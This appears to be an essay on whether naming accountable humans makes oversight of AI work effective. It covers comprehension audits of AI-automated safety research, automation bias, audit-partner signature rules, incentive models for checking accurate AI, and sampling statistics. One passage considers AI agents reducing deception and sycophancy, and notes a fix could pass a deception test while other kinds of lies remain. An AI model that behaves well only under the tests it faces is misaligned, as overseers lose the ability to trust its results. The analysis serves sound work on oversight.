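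The video is a rather weak test of whether an author can answer for the work, because nobody can ask the speaker a question. An author could rehearse a script written by an AI system and sound convincing for 25 minutes, while a nervous speaker who understood every line of the proof might do worse. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a more demanding test that a group of theory professors has recommended for hiring. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and examine how well the candidate understands them, for example by asking the candidate to explain the work at a blackboard. An interviewer can interrupt and ask what would happen if one of the assumptions were false.

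A conference may not have time for interviews. The two previous STOC meetings each received about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665 (STOC). If each paper has a 25-minute video, the 99 members of the programme committee have nearly 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours each. That is manageable, but questioning every paper's authors would take far longer. The machine learning conference ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. ICLR limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. A limit reduces the number of papers but doesn't show whether anyone understands them.

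### Safety research has no equivalent of Lean

Outside mathematics, people can test an AI checker on cases where they already know the answer. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, planted five errors in chemistry results and asked ChatGPT to evaluate them. It caught three at first, and the other two after a message claiming that a teaching assistant had seen something wrong. Five errors are too few to show much about ChatGPT's reliability. Still, a chemist could tell which answers were right, whereas AI safety researchers often disagree about whether an experiment shows anything.

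The TASTE study by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge safety research by having them choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the best of several models could have reached 60% partly by luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models that can prove famous conjectures may be little help to a manager choosing between safety projects, although experts often seem to disagree too, given the human figure.

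AI does much better when researchers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

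The measurements did part of the job that Lean does for a proof, since nobody had to understand a method to see that the score had improved. But somebody still has to judge whether a score for deception measures what people mean by deception, just as somebody has to check that the formal statement of a theorem matches the intended one. If a method stopped a model from telling the kinds of lies in the test but not other kinds, the score would still improve. Somebody who understood the method would be more likely to suspect this.

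Companies are handing more of their research to AI anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic reported that by August Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task while a human supervised, corrected and approved it. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out, a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. Figures on how often people step in don't show whether they understand the work either, just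 as the benefits officer's approval rate doesn't show how well she reviews.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose comprehension audits, which would test researchers instead of their code. An auditor would question a research team about its work, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. If nobody could explain the work, the company would have to stop using it until somebody could.

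Suppose a team at an AI company asks its agents to make a model more honest. The agents run 300 experiments and recommend a change to the training data, which cuts the rate of dishonest answers on a test from 8% to 3%. The team adopts the change. The proposal counts this as one contribution, and whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, no matter how little of it they did.

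The auditors would ideally come from outside the company, stay for months and know the field as well as the staff do. They would choose some contributions that look important or poorly reviewed, and others at random. They would read the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so the team has little time to learn what it should already know.

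The meeting might last 90 minutes. The auditors could ask what the test counts as dishonest, why the team trusted this experiment over the other 299, and how the new data could make the model worse. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer for them. They must also disclose anything they learned only after adopting the change, because the audit is about what they understood when they adopted it.

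The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, but they need only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They don't have to explain the model's behavior beyond what the field as a whole understands, because nobody could. A team could therefore meet this standard with little idea why the new data made the model more honest.

The proposal requires at least one person on the team to give an adequate answer to each important question. It rejects the stricter standard that one named person must be able to explain everything, because research is too collaborative for that. It also forbids the company to discipline anyone for a failed audit. These rules should make it harder to blame a researcher for failures they had little control over, but they depend on managers following them when a failed audit delays an important release.

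The auditors can pass the team, pass it on condition that it fixes a minor gap by a deadline, or fail it. If the team fails, further development of the contribution pauses, as does the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use. In the example, the company could not release a model trained on the new data until the team had shown that it understood the change. A senior executive would be responsible for fixing the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and require the company to withdraw affected releases. The team could appeal to a review board, but the pause would normally continue during the appeal.

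The company would audit only a sample. If a share f of contributions would fail, the probability that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and the company would need 90 to reach 99%. These figures assume that the auditors always recognise a lack of understanding, but a fluent team might fool them. Nobody has tried the method at a leading AI company.

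Even a perfect audit would show only that people understand their work, which may still be wrong. For example, the researchers might explain clearly why they chose a test of honesty that turns out to miss the most dangerous lies. Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not that anyone understands it. Safety researchers have to rely on understanding more than mathematicians do, because it is often their best way to tell whether a result is right.

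### Who signs at the AI companies

Executives rely on this research when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, staff reported on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, and the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations to the chief executive or someone he designated, and a board committee oversaw the process. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigned reviews to councils instead of a named individual.

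These executives can't repeat the tests themselves. Like a chief executive who certifies a company's accounts, they depend on having staff who can follow the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, which probably includes some of the code that runs the safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Before issuing one, an auditor confirms that the company has certain management processes, but the standard does not address whether the company's staff understand their work.

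In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

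With enough access, such evaluators could compare a risk assessment with the test results behind it and report any failed test it left out or weak safeguard it described as strong. That would give the executive better grounds for signing than her staff's assurances alone. The evaluators could also question researchers about their work, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, neither company's commitment includes testing whether staff understand that work. The paper also describes the independence of outside evaluators in general as doubtful, because they mostly depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

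Six people can't read everything a large company's AI agents produce, so they must choose what to examine, as the benefits officer does with her letters. Unlike her, they often can't find the right answer by spending longer on a case. If a model behaves well in every test, an evaluator can confirm that the tests were run and the results are genuine, but neither the evaluator nor the executive can look up how the model will behave in a situation nobody thought to test.

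## Whether naming a person makes the checking better

Legislators and employers name individuals partly in the hope that people check more carefully when they have to answer for mistakes. For this to work at the benefits office, naming the officer would have to make her try harder, and trying harder would have to make her catch more wrong letters. Many studies measure only one of these effects, and people can try much harder without becoming much more accurate.

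### Accountability and automation bias

The psychologist Linda Skitka (1998), in *Automation*, had 80 students operate a simulated aircraft and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering a red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced the events, but it failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. Students with the aid still did better across all 100 events.

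In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Making students accountable for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. So an employer who names an officer but judges her on how quickly she clears the queue shouldn't expect her to catch more mistakes.

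This is direct evidence that accountability can improve accuracy as well as effort. But the students always had the correct information in front of them and only had to look at it.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that holding professional pilots accountable did not significantly change how they performed in simulated flights. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. That may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments.

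Researchers have rarely repeated these experiments with current AI systems. Wilkins wrote in a thesis that there was surprisingly little research on accountability when people work with any kind of automation. In one experiment, people used an AI system to help choose between job applicants. Those who had read a warning about possible system errors checked its advice more thoroughly, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. A written reminder is a much weaker form of accountability than having to explain the decision to somebody afterwards, but many named officers get little more than a reminder.

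### When accountability makes people defensive

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on accountability and judgement. It concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose preferred answer they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. Tetlock later told Beck that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

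The benefits officer's job meets few of these conditions. She knows her manager wants 500 approvals a day, and people tend to adopt their audience's views when they know them. If a claimant appeals, she has to justify a letter she has already approved. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock explained that people in that position put most of their effort into finding reasons why they were right, which makes their opinions more rigid.

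An employer could ask her to explain a few decisions, before the letters go out, to someone who hasn't said what they think of those decisions. This would be closer to the conditions that help, but it would take time she doesn't have.

Employers also have to choose between judging her methods and judging her results. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, warn that judging methods can turn into a ritual in which people spend their energy on looking rigorous. But people can manipulate results. Managers at the food company Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services, at a cost to the company. An officer whose bonus depended on having few successful appeals could approve doubtful awards, because people rarely appeal when they are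 awarded too much.

### Auditors who sign their own names

Auditing provides evidence from real work. Several countries now publicly identify the audit partner, who leads the team that examines a company's accounts. In Britain, partners have had to sign audit reports personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

Nobody can directly observe how good an audit is, so researchers look for signs that a company manipulated its profits. One sign is a large abnormal accrual, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting judgements instead of cash and that the company's circumstances don't explain. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that abnormal accruals fell in the first year of the British rule. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors expressed reservations about more accounts. Compared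 with companies the rule didn't affect, abnormal accruals fell by about 4% of a company's assets, a large change.

Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or because they charged more for the personal risk. Fees are therefore weaker evidence of effort than a record of hours would be. The rule also took effect during a financial crisis, which may have affected the comparison companies differently.

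Other researchers found weaker evidence of improvement. Liu (2020), in *Real and accrual-based earnings management*, found a similar fall in abnormal accruals across British companies, but no significant change among those that had just met an earnings target, which are the companies most likely to have manipulated their profits. Blay and colleagues found no substantial change in audit quality when the Netherlands introduced a signature rule.

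A weaker rule took effect in the United States in 2017. The partner still signs the audit report in the firm's name, and the firm discloses the partner's name on a separate form, which it can file up to 35 days later. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied the first audits under this rule. Chan Li also worked on the British study.

The researchers first compared each company's accounts with those of the year before. Abnormal accruals fell, and so did a score that predicts misstatements. To test whether naming partners caused these improvements, they added two comparison groups: companies that had already identified their audit partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had reported shortly before the rule took effect. If naming partners was the cause, companies with newly named partners should have improved more than these groups. Only one of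 nine measures of quality differed significantly, which was how promptly companies recognised bad news in their earnings. Fees rose about 4% relative to the first comparison group, but not significantly relative to the second.

In the first comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the change in abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. The American rule may have had a small effect, but it was probably much smaller than the 4% fall in Britain.

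Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, finding better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the first year of the American rule. However, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the study compared that year with earlier ones and had no group of unaffected companies, so it couldn't rule out other causes.

The two countries' results could differ because signing a report feels more personal than being named on a form. Reputation may also matter less if nobody looks at the form. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that early studies found no significant market reaction when firms filed it. American partners already faced inspections, penalties and lawsuits, so publishing their names may have added little. Naming a benefits officer could likewise add little if she already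 expects to lose her job over a serious mistake.

### What the Senior Managers Regime changed

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is more like companies' arrangements for AI, but the evidence about its effects is weaker. In a PRA survey for the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of firms said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, notes that only 120 firms took part, less than a tenth of those the PRA regulates. The firms were also giving their opinion to the regulator that enforces the regime.

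Two other evaluations have the same weakness. The trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019) says the FCA interviewed 45 people at 15 banking firms for a 2019 review.

Managers may well have become more careful, but these surveys don't show that their firms made fewer mistakes. Better evidence may be possible, because the regime began to apply to banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019. Researchers could compare firms that were already covered with firms that weren't yet, much as Cunningham and colleagues did with auditors.

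Official records don't settle the matter either. In the four and a half years to October 2020, firms notified the PRA of only 16 conduct breaches among about 7,850 approved senior managers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*. That could mean senior managers behaved well, or that firms were reluctant to report their own bosses.

### Why a better AI makes vigilance more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the better an AI system is, the more it costs to keep its supervisor alert. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the supervisor must keep making an effort to review outputs that are almost always right.

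Suppose an officer has ten minutes for each letter, which is enough to find and correct any mistake. Checking is tedious, and she would do it only if it earned her an extra £1. Her manager can't see whether she checks, so he pays her a bonus for each letter that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of getting the bonus by ten percentage points, so a bonus of £10 is just enough. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking raises her chance by only one point, and the bonus has to be £100. In general, the bonus must be at least

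c / (p × q),

where c is what checking costs her, p is the AI's error rate and q is the share of errors that checking would catch. The table assumes that she checks 48 letters a day and that a wrong letter costs a claimant £400.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed for each correct letter | Bonuses for a day's 48 letters | Average loss prevented by each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10 | £480 | £40 |
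| 1% | £100 | £4,800 | £4 |
| 0.1% | £1,000 | £48,000 | £0.40 |

At an error rate of 1%, checking is worthwhile, because it prevents £4 of harm for £1 of effort. But the manager would have to pay her £100 a letter to get her to check, and nearly all of that would reward her for the AI's accuracy, since she could earn £99 a letter on average by approving everything unread. Wharton's summary suggests that organisations might respond by accepting occasional failures, or even by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. At an error rate of 0.1%, checking isn't worth the £1 of effort.

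Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally, in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, that if pay depends only on how often the final output is right, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. More complicated bonus schemes and random spot checks don't avoid this.

Their solution is to plant errors and pay people for correcting them. If the manager put a mistake in 5% of the letters and paid £20 for each one the officer corrected, checking would earn her £1 a letter on average. That would cost £48 a day, however accurate the AI was. To earn the bonus she would have to supply the right award, since otherwise she could collect every bonus by rejecting every letter. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones, or she might learn to look only for the planted ones. One option Yin and colleagues suggest is to reuse mistakes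 that people have already corrected.

Personal liability works more like a fine. If the AI got 1% of letters wrong, a £100 fine for each wrong letter she let through would give the officer the same incentive to check, and her employer wouldn't have to pay her thousands of pounds a day. But if only one mistake in five came to light, the fine would have to be £500, or £5,000 if the AI was also wrong only once in a thousand letters. An officer who checked every letter and still missed an occasional mistake could face a ruinous fine through bad luck.

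The model probably gives too much weight to money, because in it people weigh only pay against effort. Skitka's students made fewer errors when they merely expected to justify their performance. But there is some evidence that people do relax when an AI is good. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters each assess 44 job applications. According to that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a lower-quality one.

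Wharton's summary also recommends AI systems with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look. If the officer checked only the letters for claims from self-employed people, and 6% of those letters were wrong, the bonus she needed would fall from £100 to about £17.

### People who could check and people who can't

Yin and colleagues assume that a person who tries as hard as possible catches every error. This is roughly true of a lawyer who can look up each citation, or of the students in Skitka's study, who had reliable gauges. Accountability can give such people the reason they need to check.

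The officer with 58 seconds for each letter needs something other than a bonus or penalty. If she could catch only a fifth of the errors in that time, q would be 0.2 and the bonus would have to be five times as large to make her try. If the file doesn't record that a claimant's partner has moved out, q is zero for that error, and no bonus or penalty is big enough. Naito's patent examiners checked less well once a promotion cut their time for each application, although the promotion hardly made them less accountable.

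An employer could find out which problem it has by planting errors in letters and varying the conditions under which officers check them. If officers catch more errors when they have to justify their decisions, without rejecting more correct letters, they probably weren't trying hard enough before. If they improve only when they get more time or better records, naming them won't help.

Someone who could check but doesn't bother may eventually lose the ability. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how many cases people must work through themselves to keep their skills. The minimum share is

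γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is how often the AI fails, φ is how quickly people learn from its failures, and γ is how quickly their skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, people must do 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. For radiologists, the paper puts the share at more than nine cases in ten. These figures come from a model rather than from measurements of doctors, and they depend on its assumptions about learning. But if the model is even roughly right, an employer could hire an officer who is able to check the AI's work and gradually make her unable to.

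### Side effects of naming people

An officer who can't get better at recognising errors can still protect herself by rejecting more letters. Tetlock and Mellers point out that unless accountability changes people's ability, it can only change the mix of errors they make. Suppose the officer catches two of the day's five wrong letters and sends back 25 correct ones. If she became more suspicious, she could catch four, but she would also send back about 144 correct ones. (This assumes that how suspicious letters look follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong letters.) Her manager would see that she caught twice as many mistakes, while more than a hundred more people would wait for money they were due.

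She might also spend more time recording her work than doing it. If she wrote a two-minute note to justify each decision, she could properly check 40 letters a day instead of 48. American audit firms similarly objected to naming partners because they feared the partners would carry out unnecessary procedures to protect themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors under pressure did more extensive work that wasn't necessarily more effective. Notes can still be worth the time if somebody reads them and learns which letters go wrong. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), the British government proposed to reduce the regime's burden on firms while keeping its overall effect.

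Capable people may also refuse the job. *Held to account*, a report by the investment managers' trade body AIMA, warns that fear of punishment could put people off senior roles in finance. AIMA has an obvious interest in lighter rules, and its report doesn't count how many people have turned jobs down. But DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that the PRA's own evaluation identified a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended consequence of the regime. At the benefits office, the candidates who best understood the work would be the first to realise that nobody could check 500 letters a day. If they all declined, the job would go to somebody who hadn't noticed the problem or didn't mind it.

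## What a named officer must be able to do

An employer that works out what the job requires before filling it could avoid appointing someone who hasn't noticed the problem. Philosophers, psychologists and regulators have proposed tests of whether a person really controls an automated system. They largely agree that the person needs knowledge and power, but none of them specifies how many mistakes the person must catch.

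### Existing tests of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so it would behave differently if those reasons or the relevant facts changed. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits manager could test for tracking by altering old applications. The award should change if she raises a claimant's rent, but not if she changes only the layout of his payslip.

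Tracing means that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is suitably placed to take moral responsibility for it (*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026). The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver has lost control by the time of the crash but is to blame for choosing to drink. An investigator applying it would trace the officer's missed error back to the manager who set her quota.

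Neither condition establishes that the named officer is in control. The person who understands the system could be an engineer at the supplier, while the officer whose name is on the letter knows nothing about it. A system could also clear today's queue, as the manager immediately wants, but fail her longer-term aim of paying people what they are due. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals, and that someone has to decide how reliable it must be.

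Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the system or its results, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three make her morally responsible, and that fitting intentions then make her effective. Self-control includes being able to pay attention, so a job dull enough to make any normal person's mind wander can undermine it.

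The benefits officer means well and can hold a letter back. But she can't tell in 58 seconds whether a letter is wrong, and by her 400th letter of the day she may not be paying much attention. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because the answer depends on the work.

People who lack power may also feel they know less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one. They also saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash.

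*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is closer to something an employer could measure. It also distinguishes people who correct single outputs from people who study the system's results over days or weeks and can have it redesigned. Someone who answers for a whole system needs to be able to do this longer-term work, or have staff who do it for her.

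### What European and British law require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set their start date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding benefit claims, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For systems already in service and intended for public authorities, providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

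Htin objects in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws like this require a human to be present without ensuring that she is able to oversee anything. An officer could understand automation bias and have a working stop button, but still have only 58 seconds for each letter.

Britain's new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They require safeguards for significant decisions about people, such as refusing a benefit, that are made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft guidance from March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, explains what counts as meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. She should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data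 behind the decision. She has to do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough.

The ICO found that many employers wrongly thought they met this test when recruiting. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who reads the applications that software has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicked the button. By that reasoning, many of the benefits officer's letters are probably automated decisions too.

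All these tests require knowledge and some power to change the result. None requires evidence that the person catches mistakes, and they mostly leave out whether she could use her power without damaging her career. The table adds both and states the requirements in a form an employer could test.

| What the named officer must be able to do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Know how often the system is wrong, and for which claimants | Check a random sample properly and compare different types of claim |
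| Know how many errors the reviewers catch | Plant errors, count how many the reviewers recognise, and count the correct letters they reject |
| Get facts that are not in the file | Plant an error that only a phone call or an original record would reveal |
| Keep reviewers attentive | Compare how many planted errors they catch in the first and last hours of the day |
| Refuse an output, slow the system down or stop it | Hold a drill and time how long it takes |
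| Use these powers without punishment | Find out what happened to the last people who used them |

At the benefits office, the manager or the head of the agency might pass these tests. The officer can't slow the system down or stop it, so she would fail them even if she were excellent at reading letters.

### How many checks it takes to show that errors are rare

Suppose the officer catches 40% of wrong letters, about the rate at which programmers fixed hidden mistakes in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Of the day's five wrong letters, she would stop two and let three through. Over 250 working days, 750 people would receive a wrong decision.

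To learn how often the system is wrong, her manager could have someone properly check a random sample. If a share p of letters is wrong, the probability that n random letters are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The manager can be 95% confident that the error rate is below p if a rate of p would produce such a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

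p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if 300 properly checked letters contain no mistakes, the manager can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, she needs 3,000 properly checked letters with no mistakes. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 500 hours. For more complicated claims that take 20 minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours.

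These figures assume that whoever checks the sample never misses a mistake. If the checker recognises only a share d of wrong letters, the chance that a random letter is wrong and she notices is p × d, so the limit becomes

3/(n × d).

If checks catch 40% of errors, finding none in 3,000 letters shows only that the error rate is below 0.25%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 7,500 checks, or 2,500 hours at 20 minutes each.

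Even a good system will often fail this test. If it is wrong once in 2,000 letters, half the permitted rate, there is only a 22% chance that a sample of 3,000 will contain no errors. A manager who kept drawing new samples until one had no errors would make the result worthless. It is better to allow for a few errors from the start. If the sample contains one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and if it contains two, about 6.3.

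A clean sample also shows less about smaller groups. If one claimant in ten is self-employed, 3,000 random letters include about 300 to self-employed people, and a clean result shows only that the error rate in letters to this group is below 1%. The manager would need to sample the group's letters separately to learn more.

### Measuring the detection rate

The manager can plant errors and measure what share of them the officer catches. Someone else takes letters that a specialist has confirmed are correct and alters them, for example by leaving out a payslip. The altered letters go into the ordinary queue, and if the officer approves one, a colleague removes it before it reaches a claimant. The manager also counts how many correct letters the officer rejects.

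If the officer recognises 40 of 100 planted errors, her true recognition rate is probably between 30% and 50%. If she recognises 8 of 20, it could be from about 19% to 64%. A cautious manager would use the lower end of the range, which is 30% in the first case. At that rate, she would need to check 10,000 outputs without finding an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1%.

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test in which a fifth of the letters were wrong would probably overstate the share of errors the officer normally catches. Planting five errors a day would raise the share of wrong letters only from 1% to about 2%, and would still provide 100 planted errors in 20 working days. If the agency planted many more errors to keep her alert, the catch rate it measured would hold only while it kept planting that many.

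If the planted errors are copied from mistakes found on appeal, the measured detection rate may be too high, because someone was able to notice those mistakes. It also makes sense to measure different kinds of error separately. If the file omits that a partner has moved away, for example, the detection rate d is zero, and no number of checks like hers would show how common such cases are.

### Where sampling fails

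Sampling is of little use for very rare disasters. Suppose one letter in a million wrongly stops payments to someone who will lose their home without them. To show that such letters are rarer than that, one officer would have to check three million letters and find none, which would take about 250 years. At that rate, a national agency with a hundred officers like her would send 12.5 million letters a year and cause about a dozen of these disasters. The agency would do better to limit the damage a mistake can do, perhaps by requiring someone to speak to the claimant before the system stops an existing payment.

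It is also difficult to check a system that keeps changing. One officer would need about 62 working days to check 3,000 letters at ten minutes each. If the supplier updated the model every month, her results would apply to a version no longer in use. She could save time by keeping the correct decisions, running each new version on the same applications, and examining only the cases where the answers differed. Those applications would gradually become out of date as the benefit rules and the claimants' circumstances changed.

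A single fault can also cause many errors at once. A random sample of last month's letters gives a fair estimate of that month's error rate, even if many of the mistakes had the same cause. But it is a poor guide to next month, when one faulty payroll file could produce 2,000 wrong decisions in a day. To prepare for this, a manager has to find out which employers, databases and software many decisions depend on, and test what happens when each one fails.

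The most serious problem arises when nobody can establish the right answer, such as whether two claimants live together as a couple. Checking a sample then shows only how often the system's answers match the checker's. For research that nobody can confirm, a comprehension audit could at least show whether anyone understands it.

### The power to refuse, slow down or stop

An officer who learns that the system is failing also needs the power to refuse a letter, slow the system to a pace that allows proper checks, or switch it off. It helps to agree beforehand on what will trigger a stop, so that nobody has to argue about it on the day. Suppose the officer properly checks a random 960 letters a month and, at the usual error rate, expects about ten to be wrong. A rule to stop the system whenever she finds 17 or more would stop it in about 2% of months if the error rate stayed the same. If the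 error rate doubled, the rule would stop the system in the first month about 72% of the time.

A person can formally hold this power but lose it in practice. This happened in 2025 to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds work on subjects such as history and literature. Two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had created, set out to cancel grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define the term, and neither of them read any of the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes.

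McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons for cancelling the grants, but he objected that some of the grants showed no connection with DEI and asked DOGE to let those projects continue. The two men rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then sent the termination notices with his name typed as the signature. About 1,477 grants were on the lists for cancellation, and only around 40 grants awarded under the previous administration survived.

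In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that McDonald had no meaningful control over what happened to the grants. His only role in issuing the notices was to let DOGE use his name. He had what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", because he could object but nobody had to act on his objection. When lawyers later showed him examples, he could see that some of the reasons made no sense. The benefits officer has the power McDonald lacked to stop an output, but doesn't know which letter to stop.

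The law firm Sidley's *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense* explains why human review didn't help the government. The judge found "not a scintilla of evidence" that staff had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons before acting on them. There was no example of anyone reading a reason, disagreeing with it and acting differently. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, but the judge held that the government could not escape liability by blaming a tool it had chosen. Sidley concludes that companies may get little protection from a review too superficial to find errors.

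Whether a lack of disagreement is suspicious depends on how many errors there were to find. If five letters a day are wrong and the benefits officer catches 40% of them, she should reject about two a day. The chance of her rejecting none in a week is about one in 22,000, so a week without rejections would be strong evidence that she had stopped reading. But if the system were wrong only once in 100,000 letters, she would find a mistake about once every two years, and a year without disagreement would be normal.

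Reviewers with time and skill sometimes overrule AI correctly. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes radiologists who overrode an AI tool in about 2% of more than 32,000 scans and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those overrides. The article doesn't report how many errors both the radiologists and the tool missed.

People are less likely to use such a power if they could lose their job for it. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so the officer could meet their condition even if her manager would dismiss her for stopping the queue. But they note that people who must write a report after each override may avoid overriding. The ICO advised that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated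 decision making* (2019). A Vietnamese law in force since March 2026 goes further and bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms for controlling AI, the World Economic Forum article reports.

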